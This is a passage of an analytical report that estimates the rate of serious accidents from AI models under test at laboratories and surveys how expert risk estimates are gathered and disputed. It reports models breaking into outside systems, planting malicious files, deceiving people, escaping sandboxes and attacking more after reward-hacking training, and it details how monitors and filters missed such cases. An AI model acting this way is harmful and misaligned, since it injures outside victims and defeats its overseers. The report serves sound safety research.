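| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Laboratory-years per serious accident, from low to high | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs a year | 100,000 | 150,000 | 700,000 | 25,000 to 3,600 | 7-fold |
| Environment open by mistake (invented) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 170,000 to 1,700 | 100-fold |
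| Model attacks if it is open | 0.8% | 8% | 80% | 170,000 to 1,700 | 100-fold |
| Nobody stops it in time (invented) | 5% | 50% | 100% | 170,000 to 8,300 | 20-fold |
| Serious harm follows (invented) | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 | 1.7 million to 170 | 10,000-fold |

At the middle values, 75 of the 150,000 runs have an open connection and six of those lead to an attack. Staff stop three of the attacks in time, and each of the other three has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing serious harm. The result is one serious accident in about 17,000 laboratory-years.

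The number of runs is based on Anthropic's 141,006, spread over the possible periods discussed earlier. The high value adds a year of growth at Epoch AI's 4.6-fold rate. For the model's behaviour, the middle value is close to AISI's ten runs in 122. The high value comes from Anthropic's simulation of one of its break-ins. The low value is a hundredth of that, because OpenAI measured a roughly hundredfold reduction when it restored its normal protections. The chance of serious harm combines the last three steps of the earlier event tree.

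That last factor affects the result far more than the others, and it has the least evidence behind it. A laboratory that improved everything else still could not say whether its risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, but it could say that its risk had fallen by a factor of 20. The unknown factor cancels out when a laboratory compares its own risk before and after a change, provided the change did not affect that factor.

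The product of the two factors with a 100-fold range is also less uncertain than their separate ranges suggest. Anthropic's July review found six attacking runs in 141,006, which puts the product at about 1 in 23,500. If open connections were ten times as common as the middle value, the models must have attacked about a tenth as often. The product is therefore enough to estimate past risk, but an estimate of future risk needs both factors, because repairing the network changes how common open connections are and a new model changes how often attacks follow.

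### How often a model attacks

The simulated hacking test described earlier was Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 break-in. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious file, deceived a person or broke into somebody else's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, did so in 33% and 31%.

Anthropic reports 150 runs. If each model had that many, the sampling error would be about six percentage points either way on the first figure and seven or eight on the others. The larger uncertainty is whether the simulation resembles real work. The automated auditor's provocation probably raised the figures, and Anthropic does not know how often real tasks create the same conditions. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter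 of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 believed the computers were real but thought the people were bots or actors.

The 80% in the table is therefore best read as an extreme value. AISI's 8% comes from an exercise with live internet access and real targets, but it covers only that exercise and combines results from seven models.

Which model looks worst also depends on the task. A second set of simulations used ordinary programming work that a model could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of these runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none, although Sonnet 4.6 had been severely harmful in only 27% of the hacking runs. A laboratory that wants a value for this factor has to measure it on the kind of work it runs.

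Training decisions also affect the factor. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers dropping the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual behaviour.

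In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 attacked in 38% of runs after researchers deliberately trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. An outsider who knew only a model's name and size could not tell which training it had received.

### Safeguards that are off or too late

OpenAI has partly measured how much testing models without their normal protections adds to the risk. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

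If unprotected work is much riskier per hour than protected work, a small amount of it can account for most of the total risk. Suppose 95% of a laboratory's agent work runs with full protection and 5% runs without it, at 100 times the risk per hour. The unprotected 5% then accounts for 84% of the risk. Doubling the unprotected work would therefore raise the total by 84%, compared with 16% for doubling the protected work.

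Some safeguards can stay on without invalidating a test. A filter that blocks hacking requests makes a test of hacking useless, but a monitor that stops a run only when the model leaves its permitted area does not. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later found that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that version with hindsight, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors that existed in July would have performed.

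How soon a laboratory detects an accident matters as much as whether it detects it. Fifteen systems ran Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, so a review the next morning could not have prevented the harm, though it could have helped the victims and prevented a repeat.

Much of the monitoring inside Anthropic happens after agents have acted. According to thezvi, one of its two main monitors checks a 25% sample of the potentially consequential steps that agents take in the company's most common programming tools. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. Staff read roughly 50 of the remaining records a week.

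A safeguard can also be off without anyone knowing. During the eleven-month gap mentioned earlier, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models, The Next Web reports. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Nothing prompted anyone to look, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off the logging as well as the blocking.

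The gap concerned misuse rather than accidents, but it is evidence about how reliably a laboratory's safeguards run. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had sent during those months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorised attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps exist.

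That inference is sound, and it applies to the fourth factor in the product. The chance that a safeguard misses an attack is

share of work it does not cover + share it covers × chance that it misses when running.

If a filter misses 1% of attacks when it runs but is off for 5% of the work, it misses about 6% overall. Laboratories usually measure only the 1%. The filter did not run on the contractor platforms for eleven months, so its miss rate there was 100% during that time, however well it performed in tests.

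### Outside partners

Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of its testing partner's environments. In a security drive that spring, the company had reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The drive covered the company's own systems but missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced protections to adopt five measures. Testers should confirm before each evaluation that the environment is closed, and have the model itself look for ways out under close supervision, with no internet connection. Both measures make an open environment less likely. Testers should also check that the task has a solution and state what is off limits, which makes an attack less likely, and run a monitor that can end the exercise,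 which makes an attack less likely to continue.

Anthropic's experiments suggest how much clearer limits can reduce a model's actions against a real company. Researchers replayed moments from the incident in which Opus 4.7 attacked such a company, varying the evidence the model saw. With nothing changed, the model acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A registration record showing that the business was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read and did not alter anything. An explicit prohibition in the instructions cut the rate to zero. The percentages are consistent with 48 samples per condition. If that is the sample size, the 95% upper bound on the rate under an explicit prohibition is still about 6%.

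The same approach worked less well on Mythos 5. When given stronger hints that its surroundings were real, it mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A rule about wording could therefore cut the attack rate more than tenfold for one model but barely change it for another.

Using partners also changes how risk spreads across the industry, because one firm that builds tests for several laboratories can introduce a common-cause failure into all of them or, if its work is good, improve them all at once.

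### Whether past rates survive the repairs

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search. By the end of August it had restarted them with the escape classifier described earlier. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in late August while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning during all training and evaluation in which the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the work after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

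Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies slowed some releases or paused some training, but neither was stopping.

In October Anthropic went further and ended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the ban will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. The ban should prevent cases like the false police tip, which came from a test that used the real web on purpose. It does less to prevent break-ins like the earlier ones, because those tests were already supposed to be offline. Only better configuration checks, or a block that works even when the configuration is wrong, would have stopped them.

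Anthropic also tested its new detection measures against the cases it reported in October, and they blocked every one. This is weak evidence about future cases, since engineers knew what they were trying to catch. If there were ten cases and they were a fair sample of future attacks, the measures could still miss up to 26% of attacks. They are also active in most, but not all, evaluations and internal agent work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports the company as saying that alignment training alone may not be enough and that several layers are necessary.

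Past rates therefore probably overstate the risk of an exact repeat, but nobody has measured by how much. If, for illustration, the repairs covered 90% of the work and stopped every attack there, the rate would fall tenfold. If the amount of work then grew 4.6-fold a year, the yearly number of attacks would return to its old level in about 18 months. Newer models may attack less often, as the replication suggests, but more capable models can do more damage per attack, which raises the final factor in the product. Anthropic expects both monitoring and the removal of flawed training tasks to become harder as models advance.

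A long enough period without incidents could confirm that the repairs worked. The earlier estimates for Anthropic ranged from 0.7 to 7 break-ins per laboratory-year. By the rule of three, ruling out the highest rate takes about five months without an incident, and ruling out the lowest takes more than four years. These periods count as evidence only if the laboratory would have noticed an incident. Rep. Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents.

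### When a few laboratories carry most of the risk

Because the factors multiply, moderate differences in practice produce large differences in risk. In a hypothetical group of ten laboratories that do the same amount of testing, nine are equally careful. The tenth leaves environments open three times as often, its models attack three times as often, and it fails to stop attacks three times as often. Its risk is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times that of each of the others, so it accounts for 75% of the group's total risk.

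The group's average risk is 3.6 times that of a careful laboratory, but the tenth laboratory's risk is 7.5 times the average. The average also doesn't show where improvements would reduce risk most. Halving the risk at all nine careful laboratories would reduce the group's total risk by 12.5%, while bringing the tenth up to their standard would reduce it by 72%.

A survey of three of the ten laboratories, chosen at random, would have a 70% chance of missing the careless one, and would then underestimate the average by a factor of 3.6. Voluntary disclosure makes the underestimate worse if the careless laboratory also detects a smaller share of its incidents. If a careful laboratory averages one incident a year and detects 90% of its incidents, while the careless one averages 27 and detects 3%, both would report about one a year.

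There are no public data on how much real laboratories differ. The incidents of 2026 come from organisations that searched their records and published what they found, and these organisations are unlikely to be the least careful in the field. Even among them, the failures had different causes, so an estimate for one is a poor guide to the others.

This gives some support to Fouchier's argument that a laboratory with strict local precautions should not be assigned the national average risk. But such a laboratory has to show how well its precautions work, and figures on this are as scarce for AI as they were for influenza. Useful evidence would include the share of environments found open in surprise checks, the share of staged attacks that monitors stop, and how long staff take to respond. A laboratory could publish these figures without revealing much about its models.

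### Pace and oversight

Competition can affect several of the factors at once, because a laboratory in a hurry runs more tests and has less time to check each one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this pressure with three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of moving faster but counts only its own share of the added danger, so all three move faster than they would under a rule that bound them all.

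The paper's catastrophe is a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, which is much worse than California's threshold. Its monthly rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × exp(−S),

where F is the capability of the best models, v is the speed at which capability grows, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having models of that capability in use, and k(F) × v is the danger of training stronger ones. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means more months of exposure at each level. Delay reduces the total only if the first effect is larger.

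Gan's main quantities come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. Gan calls these figures judgments that serve as scenario inputs, not estimates. The 40% figure also helps set the model's rate of safety learning, so the model's results are not evidence that such a regime would work.

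The assumed regime cuts total hazard, −ln(1 − p), by 63%, from 1.39 to 0.51. Gan also runs a lower case, in which the same proportional cut in hazard reduces the probability from 25% to 10%. Someone who rejects both starting figures could still use the 63%, but it is no better supported by evidence than those figures are.

The model adds an account of how the inputs interact. A rule for all laboratories on the share of computing power used for research would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would cut it only to about 54%. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets a fraction of the benefit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in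 September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. By the same reasoning, Gan expects it not to slow the race. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work.

Hazard per laboratory-year can mislead when the length of the dangerous period changes. In the scenario, three laboratories racing for 18 months accumulate 4.5 laboratory-years, at an average hazard of 0.31 each. Under the common rule, they accumulate about 17 laboratory-years, at 0.0024 each. The rate per laboratory-year falls about 127-fold, but the total hazard falls only 33-fold because the dangerous period lasts longer. The average also doesn't show when the hazard occurs. In the scenario, three-quarters of it falls in roughly the last three months of the race, when the rate is 15 times that of the earlier months. A laboratory could therefore get through most of the period safely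 and learn little about the risk at the end.

Gan divides the hazard equally among the three laboratories and so leaves out the differences described above. If one laboratory were 27 times as dangerous as each of the others, it would account for 93% of the hazard, and a rule that only the two careful laboratories obeyed would barely reduce the total.

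## How expert estimates are obtained and disputed

The chance that an escaped model causes serious harm affects the accident rate more than anything a laboratory can measure, but there is no record from which to estimate it. Researchers fill such gaps through expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. The estimates depend on the wording of the question, the procedure and the choice of experts, and critics doubt that governments should act on them at all.

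### Surveys, Delphi rounds, test questions and panels

In a one-off survey, researchers ask many experts the same question and report the median or mean answer. The two can differ greatly when a few experts give much higher estimates than the rest. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. Surveys are cheap, but researchers don't find out whether the experts understood the question in the same way, and those who reply may differ from those who don't.

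A Delphi study adds further rounds. The experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the group, and the written reasons reveal misreadings. However, experts who overlook the same thing can agree closely and still be wrong.

Some researchers give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. In the best-known version, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert first gives ranges for quantities whose true values the researchers know or will soon learn. An expert gets more weight if the ranges contain the truth about as often as the expert claimed and are narrow enough to be useful. Suppose two experts each give ten ranges that they are 90% sure of. The first misses once and the second six times. If each of the second expert's ranges really had a 90% chance of containing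 the truth, six or more misses would occur only about once in 7,000 such tests, so that expert's opinion gets almost no weight. For AI accidents, the test questions might concern the share of test environments that inspectors find open, or how long staff take to answer an alarm. The method assumes that experts who do well on those questions are also better at estimating the risk of catastrophes.

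A forecasting panel asks the same people new questions every few months. The organisers can score short-term forecasts once the outcomes are known, often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

### Two recent studies

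The one-in-five figure quoted near the start comes from a three-round Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of the study's 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. According to MIT FutureTech, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over five years if organisations and governments kept to their existing practices.

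"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Axios described the result as a chance of harm that could kill millions, but a financial loss alone would qualify. The highest average estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, and 18 of the 24 risks averaged 10% or more. The experts still put five risks above 10% with practical safeguards in place.

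The 95% interval around the highest figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the panel's average belief, not the range in which the true chance probably lies. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. The "dangerous capabilities" category combines deliberate misuse with misaligned models and technical failures, so it gives no separate figure for accidents.

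The 24 figures also do not add up to a total, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count in several of them. If the risks were independent, taking 10% for the 18 higher ones and 5% for the other six would give an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among AI experts and 70% among superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. Members of the public gave 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that, if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035 and a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031.

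The panel also considered a far worse event, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly, and at 5% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The forecasters who wrote down their reasons largely agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one on this scale occurred.

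The two studies are hard to reconcile. An AI disaster that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would count in both, and the institute's question also covers events that kill as few as 50, so the institute's figure should be higher. But 62% multiplied by one in four gives only about a 16% chance by 2031, compared with 21.5% by late 2030 for a single category in the Delphi study. Part of the gap may come from intangible harms, which only the Delphi study counted, and from its use of means instead of medians. The panels also had different members. This gap is a reason to give little weight to a five-percentage-point difference in either study.

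### From a survey to a laboratory-year

Neither study asked about accidents at AI laboratories. The institute's answers can still give a rough upper limit on the rate of such accidents if we convert them to yearly rates with the earlier formula. The survey took place about 24.5 years before the end of 2050, so a 62% probability becomes −ln(0.38)/24.5, or about 4% a year. The last column of the table assumes that ten laboratories cause all of these events.

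| Group | Chance by the end of 2050 | Rate per year, worldwide | Rate per laboratory-year, if ten laboratories caused every event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 62% | 3.9% | 0.39% |
| Superforecasters | 70% | 4.9% | 0.49% |
| Public | 35% | 1.8% | 0.18% |

The experts' views on timing are fairly consistent with a constant annual rate. If each date means the end of that year, combining these views with the 62% gives a rate of about 3.9% a year until 2035 and 4.0% a year afterwards.

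The last column is certainly too high as an accident rate, because laboratories would not cause every event. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. A power company could cause an infrastructure event by installing a faulty AI product years after the laboratory released the model. Nobody has asked the panel what share of events would begin as accidents inside a laboratory, but if it were one in 100, the experts' figure would fall to about 0.004% per laboratory-year, or 1 in 25,000. The middle values in the previous section gave one serious accident in 17,000 laboratory-years, which would correspond to a share of about 1.5%, although the two estimates use different thresholds.

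The number of laboratories is also an assumption. Counting twenty instead of ten would halve the rate per laboratory-year but leave the total risk unchanged.

### SaferAI's method, step by step

In surveys like these, experts estimate a total and work out for themselves how the harm would come about. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, instead asks about the steps that lead to the harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-stage procedure and apply it to cyberattacks by criminals who use AI. Although that case involves misuse, the procedure could also be used to fill in an event tree for laboratory accidents.

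1. The researchers choose scenarios. The possible attackers, targets and kinds of attack combine in about 560 ways, so they keep a few representative ones.
2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. They estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, using historical records, and an outside expert reviews the estimates.
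4. They choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if the attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.
6. A computer combines the answers into a range for the yearly damage.

In the fifth stage, the experts follow a version of the Delphi method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They first answer alone and write down their reasons. They then discuss the answers as a group, with superforecasters questioning their reasoning, and give a second, private estimate. Nobody has to agree or change their mind. For each quantity, the experts state the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, and then how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. Asking for the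 extremes first is a way to reduce overconfidence.

In the sixth stage, the computer repeatedly draws a value for every quantity and multiplies them. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, because averaging the answers for each quantity can give an overall estimate that no expert believes. For example, suppose success takes two steps. One expert puts the chances at 90% and 10%, and another puts them at 10% and 90%, so both believe the overall chance is 9%. Averaging their answers for each step would give 50% and 50%, and so an overall chance of 25%.

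A single scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried having a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates rose and fell much like those of one of the two human groups. But because one model played all five roles, the estimates are not independent, and any error in the model's assumptions about AI would affect all of them.

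The third stage would need to change for laboratory accidents, because accidents that AI models cause have no rate "without AI". A natural replacement is the rate under present safeguards, and the incidents of 2026 provide some initial data for estimating it.

### Three falsified estimates

Reviewers can be too polite or too busy to challenge a number. To check for this, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities for a ransomware attack on a small business. They had replaced three of the probabilities with false values and rewritten the reasons to match. The expert objected to all three false values.

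| Stage of the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | The expert's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' program | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining wider control of the system | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

If the expert had picked three of the twelve values at random, the chance of picking exactly the three false ones would have been 1 in 220. But the appendix prints comments only on those three, so readers cannot tell how many of the other nine the expert also disputed. The researchers had also warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values, which a reviewer would not normally expect.

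The expert corrected the first estimate from 85% to 60%, which is still ten percentage points above the original. An expert who knows ransomware well can evidently spot errors of 20 to 65 percentage points in the estimated probability of a common event. But for the last step of a laboratory accident, experts would have to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, with no past cases to compare.

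### Asking for the steps or for the total

Murray and colleagues argue that experts find narrow questions easier because broad ones require them to weigh several considerations at once. Asking about each step separately also shows where experts disagree and which steps are worth researching further. Researchers can check individual steps against data even if the whole sequence has never happened.

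They acknowledge the main objection, that a list of steps always leaves out some routes. An expert who estimates only the total can allow for routes that nobody has listed. Suppose every expert thinks that the listed routes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe per laboratory-year, and that unlisted routes are nine times as likely to cause one. They all believe the total risk is 1 in 1,000, but the model gives 1 in 10,000. Engineers can add an allowance for missing causes, called a leak term. SaferAI's first version sets it to zero for simplicity.

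Splitting an estimate into steps can also hide a disagreement. Experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a researcher who asks only about the steps decides this without consulting them. For example, the risk model treats the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. In a laboratory, staff may run more tests on an AI model because it has become good at breaking into systems. The counterargument is that experts who give different totals may be imagining different events, and narrow questions make this easier to detect.

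A detailed model can also look better supported than it is. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied SaferAI's approach to the danger levels at which AI companies promise to add safeguards. They set out explicit steps and equations for cyberattacks, but the values are their own assumptions, offered as an illustration. For biological risks, they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

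Researchers can ask experts for both the probability of each step leading to an accident and the overall probability of an accident. If the step probabilities multiply to 1 in 10,000 but the same experts put the overall probability at 1 in 100, they can look for a mistaken step estimate or a route to an accident that they left out. The comparison cannot show which answer is right, and both could be wrong in the same direction.

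### Probabilities without a track record

A more basic objection is that such numbers should not guide policy, however carefully someone collects them. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make this case about human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability only from past cases, a theory, or judgment.

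Their first premise is that extinction by AI has no reference class. Car insurers can study thousands of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superhuman machine. This is a strong point about extinction, and about the last stage of a laboratory accident, when it becomes a catastrophe. It is weaker for the early stages of such accidents, which have already occurred several times.

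Another objection is that there is no theory to make up for the missing cases. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how their frequency changes with size. Nobody knows a similar law for AI incidents, so we can't estimate how often a large one will occur from the small ones, even if there are many.

Estimates have to rely on judgment, and experts' judgments differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

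Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting ordinary events is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones, which is a problem for the usual remedy of trusting whoever has forecast best in the past. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. This is because their estimates differ for only one event in 100, and the resulting difference in their scores is small compared with the variation due to chance.

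The test becomes much easier if the forecasters answer only questions about rare events. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events expects about three of them to happen. If the true chance is 0.1% each, most likely none will, a result that would have only a 5% chance if the 1% estimates were correct. A few hundred well-chosen questions about laboratory incidents could therefore reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They could not show that the same forecaster is right about a kind of event that has never happened, so part of the objection remains.

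Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to be mostly overestimates. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Some scoring rules also penalize a forecaster infinitely for giving zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of a range. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should prefer measures that help even if the risk is negligible, and they accept forecasts of more ordinary outcomes, such as AI's effect on jobs.

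In the main reply to this line of argument, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) points out that doing nothing is also a choice, and that people who manage risks routinely have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

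A rough estimate is often enough to make a decision. If a safeguard costs a laboratory $10 million a year and halves the chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage, it pays for itself when the risk of that accident is above 2% per laboratory-year. For an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, the threshold is 0.02%. Experts who disagree by a factor of ten may still all be on the same side of the threshold. When their estimates fall on both sides, as estimates of the final step probably would, the average cannot settle whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

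In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking for more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides seen so far, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides alone, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, and the gap between those two figures measures how much is unknown.

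Two experts can likewise both estimate 25% with very different amounts of evidence. One might have strong evidence on both sides, 25% for a catastrophe and 75% against. The other might have almost none, 0.1% for and 0.3% against, which is the same one-to-three ratio but leaves the remaining 99.6% unknown. New evidence should change the second expert's estimate far more. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The calculation above would still need a probability, but the answers would show whether that probability rests on evidence or is mostly a guess.

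### Eight weeks of argument

People might disagree about AI risk simply because they have not heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this over eight weeks in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned about the risk. They discussed the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

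The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that change was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They also agreed about much of the future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But they used different reference classes: the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group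 from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Neither side had evidence that would force the other to switch.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. The best one was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In 2026, METR found that agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment but not a robust one, which is closely related to this question but does not settle it.

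In the 2026 survey, by contrast, superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than AI experts did to an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The two groups disagree widely about extinction but only slightly about disasters of a more familiar size. Most accidents that a rate per laboratory-year would cover are of this more familiar size, so the deadlock of 2023 need not apply to them.

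### What insiders know and why they may be biased

The people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them. In August 2026 a source told Axios that researchers inside the laboratories were seriously concerned, and that the Hugging Face attack had begun a broader change in thinking about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). On 24 November Axios published a longer report based on more than two dozen sources, which Daily Sabah summarises in *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models, and some wanted training to stop. They worried that training teaches models to cheat for rewards, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning.

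These people have seen models and test results that no outside forecaster has. Their warnings also go against their employers' commercial interest, which makes them more credible. But readers cannot tell whether two dozen sources speak for most of the staff who work with these models or for a small worried minority, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The reported warnings also did not include a probability, a threshold for harm or a deadline.

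Insiders can also be biased in the other direction. Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to play down a danger that could delay a product, and some of Axios' sources feared that executives would put profit first. The companies replied that they might slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is true because accidents can happen during testing and internal use.

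Insiders' risk estimates can differ widely, as they did for the Space Shuttle. Price recalls that NASA's managers told the inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, or 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' rough estimate and more than 1,000 times the managers' figure. Both groups had inside knowledge, so the estimate can depend heavily on which insiders are asked. A laboratory could ask everyone who works with its unreleased models one precise question, keep the answers anonymous, and publish the response rate with separate results for managers and technical staff.

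In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving the inside information to AI forecasters instead. An outside body would run several AI models with read-only access to each laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would regularly forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if current work continued. A high enough forecast would trigger a pause, and the laboratory could resume once the forecast had stayed lower for a fixed period. The forecasters would run in sealed systems and release only their probabilities and a confidential explanation for regulators.

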